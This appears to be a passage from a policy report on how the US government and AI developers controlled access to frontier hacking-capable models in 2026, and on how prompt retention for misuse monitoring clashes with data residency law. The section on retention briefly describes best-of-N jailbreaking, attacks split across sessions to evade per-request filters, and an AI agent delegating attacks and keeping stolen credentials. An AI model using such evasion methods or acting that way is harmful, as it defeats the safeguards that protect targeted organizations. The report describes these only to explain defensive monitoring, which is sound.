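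The program partner with 400 staff could use the same grading for its own security work, checking exploit writers most closely. If it is in California and hires an outside investigator, state law requires it to tell the employee the nature and scope of the inquiry, get their written permission, and let them request a copy of the report. A witness told the Senate Judiciary Committee that these rules can prevent companies from checking for foreign influence at all, since an investigator wouldn't want the subject to read the findings.

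## How the US government chooses trusted partners

Developers are responsible for screening customers, but since the summer of 2026 the US government has also had a say in which organizations get a powerful new model first. The formal basis is an executive order that President Trump signed on 2 June, ten days before the Commerce Department cut off Anthropic's foreign users. The order doesn't mention foreign partners, and the White House has kept the detailed rules private, so foreign companies have to work out where they stand from news reports and what happened with earlier models.

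### The four steps in Executive Order 14409

*Executive Order 14409* (2026) deals with new models in a single section, which gave a group of agencies 60 days, until 1 August, to design a four-step process.

Under the order, the first step is a classified test of a model's hacking ability. The Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps protect civilian networks, must develop the test and decide what result meets the threshold. The order doesn't require them to test for other dangers, such as help with biological weapons.

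The director of the NSA then decides whether a given model crosses the threshold and is therefore a "covered frontier model". The director has to consult the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser and the head of CISA, among others. A developer can ask for a decision while it is still building the model. The law firm Latham & Watkins advises companies whose models have significant hacking ability to expect that they will need to request one, since they can't see the test.

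Next, the developer can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to "other trusted partners". The word "other" implies that the government is itself a trusted partner, one that gets access first. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, a briefing for members of Congress, also describes the 30 days as coming before the partners' release, although some news reports have described them as coming before public release. If a developer planned to give a model to its partners on 31 March and to the public on 30 April, officials could have it from 1 March, two months before the public.

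In the last step, the developer and the government "collaborate" to select the trusted partners that will get early access, with the aim of promoting secure innovation and protecting critical infrastructure. The order doesn't define a trusted partner, set any criteria, or specify who decides if they disagree about a partner. Another section directs CISA to help certain users get security tools, including covered models "where appropriate". Its examples are all American: federal agencies, state and local authorities, rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities.

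### What the order does not create

The order states that nothing in its section on new models authorizes "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". According to Just Security, the president couldn't lawfully have created such a requirement through the order anyway, because the order doesn't rely on a statute that would allow it and Congress hasn't passed a new one.

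Two of the order's closing provisions matter as much as that denial. One preserves departments' existing legal authority, so the Commerce Department could still use export controls against a developer, as it did ten days later. Under the other, the order creates no right that anyone can enforce in court against the government. Presidents routinely put this clause in executive orders, so it isn't aimed at AI companies. But it means that an American or foreign organization left off a partner list can't sue on the ground that officials failed to follow the order's steps.

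This process concerns which customers an American developer may serve first, while US review of foreign investment examines individual foreign purchases of American businesses under a statute with published rules and deadlines.

### GPT-5.6 and the first approved group

The government began choosing, or at least checking, early users before the agencies had finished designing the process. The White House offices for cyber and science policy asked OpenAI to limit its next model, GPT-5.6, to a small set of government-approved partners. This was the first time the government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026).

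OpenAI complied on 26 June. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called it "bad news" that the company was launching a limited preview instead of the open release it had planned. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the Center for American Progress, quotes OpenAI as writing that it had shared the partners' participation with the government. O'Brien (2026), in the Associated Press article *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers*, reported that only customers the administration had approved could use the model. OpenAI described sharing names, which is different from needing approval for each one, and its wording leaves open whether officials removed anyone.

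On 8 July, Axios reported that the administration had given OpenAI "the green light" for a broad launch. The restriction had lasted 12 days. Unlike the June order against Anthropic, which sorted people by nationality, it applied to everyone outside OpenAI's preview group, including Americans. A foreign customer inside the group would have had the model early. OpenAI didn't publish the group's members, so it is unclear whether any were foreign.

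OpenAI said it didn't think this kind of process should become "the long-term default". But it had little reason to refuse, two weeks after the Commerce Department forced a competitor to withdraw its newest products.

Even the government's own users could not count on access. If news reports from June are right, the NSA's red teams lost access to Mythos for a time. The NSA decides which models are dangerous enough to restrict, and Mythos is the best-known of them.

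### Conflicting accounts of who decides

In July, CNBC reported, citing two people familiar with the matter, that officials had begun to dictate which companies could use new frontier models, a decision that Anthropic and OpenAI had previously made themselves (reprinted in ChinaTechNews, *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models*, 2026). *The White House is now deciding who gets access* (Constantin, 2026) summarized the change as a requirement that the government approve the partner lists of Glasswing and Daybreak.

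A White House official told CNBC that the government doesn't provide approvals for private companies' releases. According to Benzinga's *Trump Administration Seeks Control*, the same official said that the companies alone decide when and how widely to release a model. This doesn't quite answer the report, because a company that chooses its own release date may still need the government's agreement on its early users, and the order gives the government a part in choosing them.

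It is also unclear which office would choose the partners. Quartz, citing CNBC, describes a program called Gold Eagle as a central government body with the authority to decide which partners join a model's rollout. *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* (2026), from the law firm Wiley, describes it as a clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities that AI models find. Wiley's description matches the order, which asks for a clearinghouse to coordinate scanning, check reported flaws and distribute patches, but gives it no role in selecting partners. Gold Eagle may also have been given the job of selecting partners, or CNBC's source may have confused two new programs.

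Anthropic's later actions suggest that the government's role depends on the model and the level of access. In September, Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 only to a set of American organizations and wrote that it was working with the government to expand access. But its October application rules promise a joint review with the government only for Specialized Access, the highest of three levels. The July reports seem accurate for the first weeks of a new model but exaggerated for an ordinary Portuguese or Canadian security team that applies later for a lower level.

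### The framework that the White House didn't publish

On 3 August, a White House official said the framework was complete by the deadline. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft. The framework was supposed to cover the security and confidentiality rules for the government's 30 days of access, and which trusted partners would also get early access (Axios, 2026, *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors*). The White House wouldn't disclose who had seen the document or when companies would start using it (Constantin, 2026, *The White House says its AI framework is done*).

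Officials went over the framework with invited companies the next day. Other companies and allied governments had to guess at its contents, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026). Outsiders had expected to see the framework because the order classified the hacking test and the threshold but not the framework itself. "Just because things are unclassified that doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them", an official told Axios.

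One provision of the plan did become known, an exemption for lower-cost open models, which Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026) reported in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models*. Foreign defenders who can't get a covered model could therefore still use open ones, and so could attackers.

By September, companies badly wanted trusted-partner status but did not know how to get it. The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House’s AI Whitelist* called membership perhaps "one of the hottest tickets in corporate America" and found that nobody outside the administration understood how the program worked. Organizations from the left and right jointly wrote to request the framework's release, according to Semafor's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026). Stan (2026) pointed out in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent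 advantage* that developers of open-source models had largely missed the preview that big companies received.

Officials also told the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the Commerce Department's testing body, to pause public reports on the models it reviews while agencies carried out the order, according to a Wall Street Journal story summarized in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. Those reports would have helped foreign security agencies that can't test a model themselves decide whether to pursue early access.

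The framework's text was still unpublished on 13 October, when *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) listed what outsiders didn't know, including which models the framework covers, who has access to it, and whether it prevents developers from sharing models with foreign governments.

### The task force and its December deadlines

In October a new White House body, the Super Intelligence Force, took over the most visible part of AI policy. On 9 October it told developers that they must report security incidents involving their models, and it adopted its charter the following week (Gold, 2026, *White House’s AI task force gets to work*). It started with a 120-day clock that would run out in February 2027 (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*).

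On 3 December, the task force's chairs and the heads of AI companies set deadlines for four main goals of their nonbinding accord. Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) quotes Semafor's report that developers have until the end of the month to hire external safety auditors. This goal concerns how developers check their models, not who may use them. It is unclear how the accord relates to the August framework, or whether the task force will take over the selection of partners. The accord adds no way to become a trusted partner beyond those that existed in September.

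### Foreign companies as trusted partners

The order's text does not exclude foreign companies. Its stated purpose for early access is to strengthen "critical infrastructure", without specifying American infrastructure. But the order also declares an "America First" approach to cybersecurity, and no official has to consider a foreign applicant.

The record on admitting foreign organizations is mixed so far. Before June, the administration approved Anthropic's list of 111 organizations for Mythos, many of them overseas. The 26 June exemption readmitted only American organizations and their foreign employees. When the controls ended, Anthropic and the administration kept working on expanding Glasswing abroad. However, Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026) described the administration as blocking allies from the world's most powerful models and noted that Commerce could still revoke access.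 In September, Mythos 5.1 again went only to American organizations.

The pattern suggests that a foreign company can become a trusted partner, but usually later than an American one and after the developer has talked separately with officials. The length of the delay isn't published, and the company can't see whether anyone in Washington is working on its case, which makes it hard to choose security tools a year ahead.

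The law firm Wilson Sonsini warns in *Trump Administration Issues Executive Order on Advanced AI Innovation and Security* that trusted partners may be asked to disclose sensitive information and agree to continuing collaboration with the US government. An American bank has dealt with its own regulators for decades, but a Polish grid operator would probably need its government's permission to describe its weak points to the NSA, and might not get it.

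The rules for an American partner's foreign staff are just as unclear. The Commerce Department's June exemption explicitly covered them, but it was part of an export order that has since ended. The executive order requires protection against insider risk, but only while the government has access to the model.

### Sharing a model with an allied government first

Britain's AI Security Institute would be the easiest foreign agency to trust. For years, leading developers had given it new models to test before release, and it had helped to test Fable 5 before the June launch. In early September, Semafor reported that Anthropic had declined to submit its latest model, which raised fears in Britain that only the US government would review frontier AI.

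Two weeks later, Politico reported a likely explanation. The White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with the institute until the US government had tested them. Reuters' *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026) notes that Politico relied on a senior administration official and one other person, but a British official then confirmed the story to Bloomberg. The administration wanted to be sure American systems were secure before partners received the models. Asked why, the senior official said "because they're American companies" and that this had been the policy for every new frontier model, as quoted by Stan (2026) in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*.

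The order gives that position some support. If the British institute counts as one of the "other trusted partners", a developer that takes part in the framework gives the US government access up to 30 days before the institute. If it doesn't count, the order doesn't cover the institute's access, and a developer could argue that it is free to send a model to London and Washington on the same day. The framework may settle the point, but the institute can't read the framework.

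The administration had reversed the request by 11 October, according to the Telegraph. *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026), a Reuters report in the Straits Times, describes the change as a softer stance on international cooperation, though neither the White House nor the two developers had responded to Reuters.

The reversal restored early testing by one allied institute. It didn't give early access to British hospitals or banks, which need the model to find flaws in their own systems. It also left access unresolved for countries such as Poland or Brazil, whose agencies had no similar arrangement to restore. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) had criticized recurring "flip-flopping" in US control of these models in July, and the British request was another example.

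### Arguments for government selection

Officials can know things about an organization that a developer can't. An intelligence agency may have learned that a hostile intelligence service is inside a telecom company's network, and it often can't explain how it found out. A developer that chose partners alone might unknowingly give its best hacking model to a compromised company.

SK Telecom is reportedly the company that Anthropic dropped in the spring over suspected ties to China. Its case illustrates both the argument for letting officials choose partners because they have secret information and the weakness of that argument. The company denied the suspicion but had no forum in which to answer the evidence. Secret information is also a better reason to let officials veto companies than to let them choose the whole list. They could reject the few companies that worry them and leave the rest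 of the choice to the developer, which knows more about whose software matters.

Supporters can also argue that one government standard is fairer than several private ones. Anthropic and OpenAI serve different countries and apply different tests, and some of Glasswing's launch partners are also Anthropic's investors or cloud suppliers. The Register's *Trump's AI E-(I)-O could let feds pick winners and losers* quotes Juan Londoño, an analyst at the Cato Institute, calling the order a step in the right direction, although the libertarian think tank is usually wary of regulation.

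But a common standard helps applicants only if they can read it. Investors and executives told Axios they wanted rules instead of ad hoc decisions about access. Mark Pincus, who founded the games company Zynga and has invested in OpenAI and Anthropic, said in *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* (2026) that "it's hard to build when there's a moving target".

### Objections to it

There is a reasonable case for keeping the hacking test secret. A developer that knew the exact threshold could train a model to score just below it, and Siméon Campos, an AI startup founder, warned in the same Axios article that companies might game any benchmark. That argument doesn't apply to the criteria for choosing partners, because if the government announced that it wanted partners with strong logins and a record of fixing flaws, applicants that fell short could qualify only by improving their security.

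The critics worry more about favoritism. Londoño wrote that the vague criteria give the executive "a great deal of discretion" and could let it use access as a weapon against companies. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, imagines officials secretly accepting the Republican National Committee as a trusted partner and rejecting the Democrats before an election. It offers no evidence that anything like this has happened. Private developers can play favorites too, and some organizations lobbied for two months to join Glasswing. But an organization that Anthropic turns down can still apply to OpenAI, while one that officials reject may be shut out of early access at both.

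A company left off the government's list also cannot appeal, and it may not even know that anyone considered it. One defense is that nobody is entitled to a company's unreleased product, and private programs can be just as strict. But the people whom OpenAI removed by mistake in August could read the requirements and reapply.

### Whether this amounts to licensing

Adam Conner's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that the June order against Anthropic, the limited preview of GPT-5.6 and the "green light" of 8 July together amount to a licensing regime, though it acknowledges that no single step created one. Insurance Journal's *Anthropic Block Marks US Reversal, Warning to Silicon Valley* (2026) had reached a similar conclusion in mid-June, before the GPT-5.6 request.

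The White House has the stronger legal case in this argument, because a licensing regime forbids a sale until the government agrees, and no rule forbade OpenAI to release GPT-5.6 on 26 June. But the critics are mostly right in practice, because a government request is hard to treat as optional when Commerce has just shown that it can stop a model within hours. The head of Commerce's export bureau told Congress in July that companies had noticed this.

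In an article on the order, Just Security predicted that courts would quickly block a permitting process without plausible statutory backing. That would require somebody to sue, but OpenAI accepted the request and negotiated a release, much as Anthropic had done.

Conner concedes that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate, and he wants Congress to give the government a temporary power to restrict dangerous models, with mandatory disclosure and court review. Some bills now in Congress would move in that direction.

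Whether a license is formal or informal matters particularly to foreign organizations. Under a formal system, a hospital in Lyon could file an application, or its government could raise a specific refusal with Washington. Under the current informal system, the hospital may only notice that the developer hasn't offered it the model, and neither the developer nor the White House has to say who made that choice.

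## Data retention for misuse monitoring against data residency rules

A foreign organization can pass every check on nationality, ownership and trust and still be unable to use a model. The developer wants to keep prompts for a while to catch misuse, but laws, regulators or contracts may bar the organization from storing its code, its customers' personal data or a list of unfixed flaws abroad or with another company.

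### Why developers want to keep prompts

A filter that looks at one request at a time misses an attack spread over several. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) quotes an example from Aleah Houze, OpenAI's head of product policy. Someone asks about the weaknesses in a company's software in one conversation and about remote access or what security tools can detect in a later one, and neither question looks alarming alone.

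Some attackers send hundreds of slightly different versions of a forbidden request in the hope that one gets through, a method called best-of-N jailbreaking. Anyone who can see all the requests together will notice the pattern. *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes a larger case from Anthropic's September threat report, an operation against about 50 organizations in which an AI agent delegated attack tasks to other agents and kept stolen credentials from one session to the next.

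Trusted access programs need misuse monitoring more than most services do, because their members, and anyone who steals a member's login, get fewer refusals. But the retained records are also worth stealing, because a month of prompts and answers from a bank's security team is a good guide to the bank's weak points.

### The rule of 9 June 2026

Anthropic introduced its retention rule with Fable 5 and Mythos 5. It applies to what the company calls Covered Models, a label unrelated to the "covered frontier models" of the June executive order. Anthropic's *Covered Models* now lists six: versions 5, 5.1 and 5.2 of both Fable and Mythos. Anthropic requires prompts and answers for these models to be kept for at least 30 days on every platform that offers them. They are then deleted automatically, unless a safety investigation or a legal duty requires keeping a record longer.

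Most customers noticed no change, because Anthropic already kept their conversations. The rule affected companies that had negotiated zero data retention. *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security* (Forrester, 2026) reports that using a Mythos-class model voided such an agreement for that traffic, with no way to opt out. These companies could keep zero retention only by staying with older models. Microsoft restricted its staff's use of the newer models, according to *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* (Willing, 2026).

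Anthropic had written in an August risk report, quoted by Axios, that the rule would be unpopular and could hurt its business, especially if competitors didn't follow, but that it was essential for detecting attacks that span several requests.

By default, no Anthropic employee can read the retained conversations. Automated systems scan them, and if they flag something, one of a small group of approved reviewers may open the record. A log that reviewers can't alter records each access, according to Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models*. The company also promises not to train new models on these conversations.

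Forrester pointed out that the 30-day retention period matched the government's preview period in the executive order, and called safety monitoring and possible government visibility "adjacent concepts". An Anthropic spokesperson told CyberScoop that the retention policies had nothing to do with the order. The match is probably a coincidence, since the order gives officials early access to models, not to customers' conversations. But a foreign security officer still has good reason to ask who else could obtain the records, and the answer depends more on the law than on Anthropic's intentions.

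### Amazon's "provider data share" setting

Many large customers use Claude through a cloud company they have already vetted. Amazon's service, Bedrock, lets customers choose how it treats their data. In June, AWS's *Data retention* described a setting called "none", under which Amazon stored nothing, and another called "provider_data_share", which let Amazon keep prompts and answers and share them with the model's developer. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 worked only with the sharing setting, so companies that tried to use them with "none" got an error message.

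AWS, Amazon's cloud division, warned customers who opted in that their data would "leave AWS's data and security boundary", as quoted by Securosis. But Anthropic told customers in June that retained data from Bedrock "stays in AWS". The two companies contradicted each other on whether the data leaves AWS, which is what a European bank would care about most.

Amazon has since changed its rule to match Anthropic's description. According to the current version of AWS's *Data retention*, the sharing setting is a legacy setting, and Amazon doesn't pass content to model developers. Customers who want Fable choose a newer setting, "aws_review", under which Amazon keeps the material for up to 30 days and its own staff carry out the human review that Anthropic requires. According to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*, they review only traffic that an automated classifier has flagged.

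Customers who chose the old setting in June don't have to do anything, but they have still given a permission that Amazon doesn't currently use, so a careful customer would switch.

Customers can also be wrong about where the copy is stored. If a company lets Amazon send its requests to whichever region has spare capacity, the records stay in the region that handled each request, which may not be the one the company chose. InfoQ (2026) warned that security tools that monitor Bedrock wouldn't notice a change in the retention setting unless an administrator added a new source of events. But administrators can block every retention setting except "none" across the company and make exceptions for approved accounts.

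Data retention varies across the other ways to access Claude. Google keeps retained data within its own cloud, as Amazon now does. A Microsoft customer with zero retention has to create a separate Azure subscription for these models. Anthropic also sells Claude Platform on AWS, where Anthropic itself handles the retained data, so who holds an AWS customer's prompts depends on which service it uses.

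### Enterprise Frontier Safeguards

On 1 September, Anthropic announced Enterprise Frontier Safeguards (EFS), which it had designed with more than 100 customers. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* explains that regulated companies found it hard to have another party hold their data, because they would have to notify their customers and rewrite contracts. Many must also follow rules about who may see certain information, and wanted only their own cleared staff to read their data.

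Under EFS, the copies of prompts and answers go into a cloud storage account that the customer controls. The customer sets the access rules and can encrypt the copies with its own keys. Automated systems scan a rolling window of this material for signs of misuse, such as attempts to develop cyber or biological weapons or the use of a stolen login. If they find a suspicious pattern, they create a report called a Safety Case, which contains no prompts or answers. The customer's security team collects the report and investigates. According to Pogorelec, neither Anthropic's staff nor the cloud company's can read the conversations.

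Anthropic describes this as offering the privacy of zero data retention, which is accurate only if the phrase means that Anthropic retains nothing, because a copy still has to exist. *Claude Fable 5 data retention may move to your cloud, not vanish* (Popular AI, 2026) argued before the announcement that letting customers hold the copy doesn't answer those who object to having one at all. A law firm that has promised a client to keep no record of certain documents would still break that promise by holding the copy itself.

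Anthropic charges nothing for EFS, but the customer pays its cloud provider to store and move the data. The customer also has to handle the alerts, because the queue is now ["yours to staff"]. A large bank already has people for this, but a water utility with two IT staff might be better off letting Amazon keep the records.

Reporting to the customer works well when someone has stolen an employee's login or an AI agent has exceeded its instructions, because the customer wants to know about both. It helps much less if the customer is the attacker. Anthropic therefore still relies on vetting customers beforehand and on filters that screen each incoming request, and these filters stay on under EFS.

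### Who can use it now

EFS entered public beta in November. It works through Anthropic's platform, Claude Platform on AWS, Amazon Bedrock and Google Cloud, with support for Microsoft's service still to come. On Bedrock and Google Cloud, the cloud company runs the monitoring and the data stays in its environment. Anthropic decides which organizations are eligible, and its *Enterprise Frontier Safeguards* states that applying doesn't guarantee access.

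Bonifacic (2026), in *Anthropic softens its data retention policy for Mythos and Fable model use*, reports that the November change covers both model families. Under the temporary arrangement that preceded it, eligible customers have been able since September to use Fable 5, 5.1 and 5.2, but not Mythos, with zero retention for their own internal business applications. The companies with the most sensitive material, those using Mythos to search their own systems for flaws, therefore had no such interim relief. On Amazon, the temporary arrangement ends on 31 December 2026.

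The banks Anthropic names as helping to design EFS, including Goldman Sachs and Wells Fargo, are all American. Their main concerns were who holds the data and who reads it. A European bank shares those concerns but may also care about the nationality of the company that runs the storage, and EFS does little to address that.

### What OpenAI requires

OpenAI kept zero retention for eligible business customers when Anthropic dropped it. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) describes Private Safety Processing, a monitoring system the company previewed on 19 August. As in EFS, automated systems look for patterns across a customer's requests while the content stays on the customer's infrastructure. OpenAI was also developing an option under which it would store the content, encrypted with keys that only the customer holds.

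OpenAI's system sends the customer the full alert about a suspected problem. OpenAI receives only the alert's category and severity, which it can use to decide whether to restrict the account. A customer that wants to appeal can choose to show OpenAI the relevant material. OpenAI can therefore act against a malicious customer, but it has to do so without seeing the evidence, and a penetration tester's authorized work might well produce the same category and severity as a real attack.

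Daybreak members arrange zero retention separately, and OpenAI tells those who use GPT-6 Cyber from a zero-retention project to check that Private Safety Processing is set up. For OpenAI's models on Bedrock, Amazon keeps only the traffic a classifier flags, for up to 30 days, and eligible customers can ask it to keep nothing. Amazon keeps all Fable traffic by default. OpenAI's one exception to zero retention, which applies everywhere, is for images flagged as possible child sexual abuse material, because American law requires it to report them.

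### What European law requires

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) protects personal data, so it doesn't cover source code or a list of flaws unless they contain information about people. It also doesn't require companies to keep data inside the European Union. Willing's claim that storing proprietary data under Anthropic's rule violated the GDPR is therefore too strong.

When prompts contain personal data, the GDPR allows a company to keep it only as long as the purpose requires. Thirty days for detecting attacks is probably defensible, since the regulation recognizes network security as a legitimate interest. Anthropic's role is harder to settle. A supplier that acts as a "processor" may handle data only on its customer's instructions. A developer that keeps prompts for its own safety purposes starts to look like a "controller", which is responsible in its own right, and the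 customer then needs a legal basis for sharing the data with it.

Sending personal data outside the EU requires a further justification. The European Commission decided in 2023 that American companies that certify under the EU-US Data Privacy Framework offer adequate protection. The EU's General Court rejected a challenge to that decision in September 2025, and the challenger appealed. Other companies use standard contract clauses that the Commission has approved. European data protection authorities also treat remote access from outside the EU as a transfer, so a supplier in Seattle that reads a record stored in Frankfurt needs the same justification as one that copies it there.

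Banks have additional duties under the Digital Operational Resilience Act, which has applied since January 2025. A bank's contract with a technology supplier must name the countries where the supplier will store and process data, and the supplier must give notice before changing them. If the service supports a critical function, the bank and its supervisor must be able to inspect the supplier, and the bank needs a plan for ending its use of the service. The NIS2 directive requires operators of power, water and transport, among others, to manage risks from their suppliers.

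None of these laws forbids a European bank or power company to use an American model that keeps records for 30 days. They do slow adoption, because the organization has to assess the supplier, change the contract and document its reasons. An outright ban is more likely to come from a customer contract, a national rule or the organization's own policy. For instance, a 2024 French law requires government bodies that store particularly sensitive data in a private company's cloud to choose a service that protects it from authorities outside the EU.

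### Storage in Frankfurt and orders from Washington

The French rule is about control as well as location. Under the US CLOUD Act of 2018, a communications or cloud provider subject to American jurisdiction must produce data in its "possession, custody, or control" when it receives a valid order, wherever the data is. An American judge can therefore order Amazon to produce data stored on its servers in Frankfurt. But officials generally need a warrant for the content of stored files, and Justice Department guidance from 2017 advises prosecutors to ask a company for its own data before going to its cloud provider.

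Under the GDPR, however, a foreign court order isn't in itself a valid ground for sending personal data out of the EU. The order must be based on an international agreement, or the transfer must have another ground that the regulation accepts. An American cloud company could therefore receive an order that it can't obey without breaking European law.

EFS reduces this exposure but doesn't remove it. Anthropic no longer has a copy to hand over, and a cloud company that holds only encrypted files can hand over only those. But a customer-managed key may still sit in the cloud company's key service. The monitoring software also has to read the conversations in plain text to find anything, so the provider's systems have some access to the content. It is unclear whether a court could order a provider to use that access. The storage services that EFS works with belong to American companies, so a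 customer can't have a European company hold its records, even though it can choose the city where they are kept.

### India and China

An April 2018 Reserve Bank of India circular requires payment system operators to store all payment data only in India, except for the foreign part of an international transaction. The Reserve Bank clarified in 2019 that companies may process payments abroad, but must delete the data there and bring it back to India within one business day or 24 hours, whichever is sooner. A developer that kept an Indian bank's payment records abroad for 30 days would exceed that limit about thirtyfold.

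Source code isn't payment data, so an Indian bank could scan its software if it first removed any real transactions from the test files. EFS with storage in Mumbai would solve more of the problem. Pogorelec reports that no provider keeps a copy once the material moves to the customer's storage. The bank would need a promise that the move happens within a day.

India also requires companies to keep some records six times as long as Anthropic does. Directions issued in April 2022 by its cyber emergency agency, CERT-In, order companies to keep their computer system logs in India for 180 days. The agency later accepted copies abroad if the company can produce them on request. An Indian company whose AI use falls under these directions therefore couldn't rely on zero retention.

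Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI serves customers in China, but a European manufacturer with a Chinese subsidiary may still have to comply with Chinese law when it scans code from all its offices. China's Cybersecurity Law requires operators of critical infrastructure to store personal information and "important data" from their Chinese operations inside the country, and to pass a security assessment before sending any abroad. The Data Security Law of 2021 forbids organizations to give data stored in China to foreign courts or police without official approval.

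A set of Chinese regulations on software flaws, in force since September 2021, bears most directly on this kind of work. People who find a vulnerability that isn't yet public may not give the information to foreign organizations or individuals, except the maker of the affected product. Makers must report flaws in their own products to the industry ministry within two days. If the manufacturer's Chinese staff found a flaw in a supplier's software and sent the details to a model in Virginia for checking, they could break the ban on sharing. Customer-held storage doesn't help, because the ban applies to passing the information on, regardless of how long anyone stores it.

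### The EU agency's talks with Anthropic

The same problem came up when the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, negotiated access to Mythos in the weeks before the June launch. The talks covered how much access Anthropic itself would have to EU systems when European bodies used the model, according to people familiar with the talks cited by the Financial Times and reported in heise's *Anthropic opens Mythos*. An ENISA spokesperson confirmed only that the conditions were still under negotiation. Pisonero Hernández's *Anthropic offers ENISA access to its Mythos model* quotes a source who said the parties needed a framework "guaranteeing secure access".

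ENISA handles reports about weaknesses in many countries' systems, so what it would put into a model is more sensitive than one company's code. A developer that monitored ENISA's use would learn which European systems worry the agency, even if it saw only the subjects of the requests. Without monitoring, Anthropic would be giving ENISA a powerful hacking tool and couldn't check how it was used. Neither side has published the terms, and the talks took place before both the 30-day rule and EFS. Letting ENISA hold its own records would address much of the agency's concern, but Anthropic would then have to trust ENISA to investigate itself.

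### A bank scanning its payment code

Suppose a Dutch bank has joined Anthropic's program and wants Mythos to check the software that authorizes card payments. It uses the model through Amazon's data centers in Frankfurt and has a zero-retention agreement. Every night the bank sends 2,000 requests containing the latest code.

With 30-day retention, somebody would hold about 60,000 of these requests and their answers at any time. The limit applies to each record, and every nightly scan reports an unfixed flaw again. If the bank needs 45 days to fix a serious flaw found in the first scan, the last report expires about 75 days after that scan, so a description of the flaw exists the whole time it is open and for a month afterwards.

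| | Amazon's rule in June 2026 | Amazon's current default | Enterprise Frontier Safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who holds the records | Amazon, with permission to share them with Anthropic | Amazon | The bank, in its own Amazon storage account |
| Who may read a flagged record | Anthropic's reviewers | Amazon's reviewers | The bank's security staff |
| Who could receive a US order for them | Amazon and Anthropic | Amazon | Amazon, for encrypted files |

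In June the bank's first request would have failed. To continue, the bank would have had to give up zero retention for the project, accept Anthropic as a new holder of its data, amend the contract, and record where the copies would be stored. Its data protection officer would have asked why test files with real cardholders' names were going to a company in San Francisco. The bank could have replaced the names with invented ones, which it should do in any case, but it couldn't have removed the flaws from the model's answers, since finding them was the purpose of the scan.

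Amazon's current default is easier to approve because the bank already has a contract with Amazon and doesn't have to add Anthropic as a holder of its data. But an Amazon reviewer might read about an unpatched vulnerability in the payment system. Amazon's current instructions name only the Fable models, so the bank would have to ask which terms apply to Mythos.

EFS would let the bank's own staff do that reading. The bank would have to confirm that it is eligible and that its version of Mythos is covered, restrict storage and processing to Frankfurt, and decide where to keep the encryption keys. It would then hold the 60,000 records itself and have to guard them as carefully as the payment system they describe. If its board refused to leave even encrypted files with an American company, the bank could scan with an older Claude model under zero retention and assign more people to check the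 results.

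## Which countries have access, and when they got it

For much of 2026, developers had agreed to serve few organizations outside the United States. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has published a full list of these organizations. Anthropic declined to name the members it added to Project Glasswing in June, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Offers Mythos Model Access to 150 Additional Groups* (2026). Public information comes from a few ministers and spokespeople who confirmed access, and from unnamed people who talked to reporters.

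The table covers selective access, meaning testing by public bodies, membership in Glasswing, and OpenAI's offer to the European Union. It leaves out ordinary applications, which organizations can now make from any country the developer serves. "Reported" marks a claim based on unnamed sources. All dates are in 2026.

| Country or body | Model | Route | Offered | Usable | Latest known status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
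| Britain: AI Security Institute | Mythos Preview | Testing for the developer | Not public | April | Reportedly without Mythos 5.1 in September; Washington reportedly dropped its objection to early testing in October |
| Japan: three largest banks | Mythos Preview | US Treasury visit, then Anthropic | 12 May (reported) | Expected by late May; unconfirmed | Unknown |
| EU: Commission and the cybersecurity agency ENISA | GPT-5.5-Cyber, then GPT-5.6-Cyber and GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI's offer | About 11 May | First model by 1 July, the others by 10 September | Access confirmed on 10 September |
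| EU: ENISA | Mythos 5 | Glasswing | 30–31 May (reported) | By 10 September | Testing it in September, without Mythos 5.1 |
| Canada: Canadian Centre for Cyber Security | Mythos Preview | Glasswing | Not public | By 2 June | Still a participant on 24 June |
| South Korea: Samsung, SK Hynix | Mythos Preview | Glasswing | 2 June (reported) | Unconfirmed | Unknown |
| South Korea: SK Telecom | Mythos Preview | Glasswing | 2 June (reported) | Unconfirmed | Reportedly cut off before 12 June |
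| NATO | Mythos Preview | Glasswing | 2 June (reported) | Unconfirmed | Reportedly still a member in September |
| Belgium: Euroclear, Swift | Mythos Preview | Glasswing | 2 June (reported) | Unconfirmed | Unknown |
| Australia, New Zealand, India, France, Germany, Italy, Spain, the Netherlands, Sweden, Switzerland | Mythos Preview | Glasswing | 2 June (reported) | Unconfirmed | Members' names not public |
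| United Arab Emirates | None reported | None | None | None | An official asked in July for partners to have a say |
| China | None | None | None | None | Both developers exclude it |

### The first foreign user

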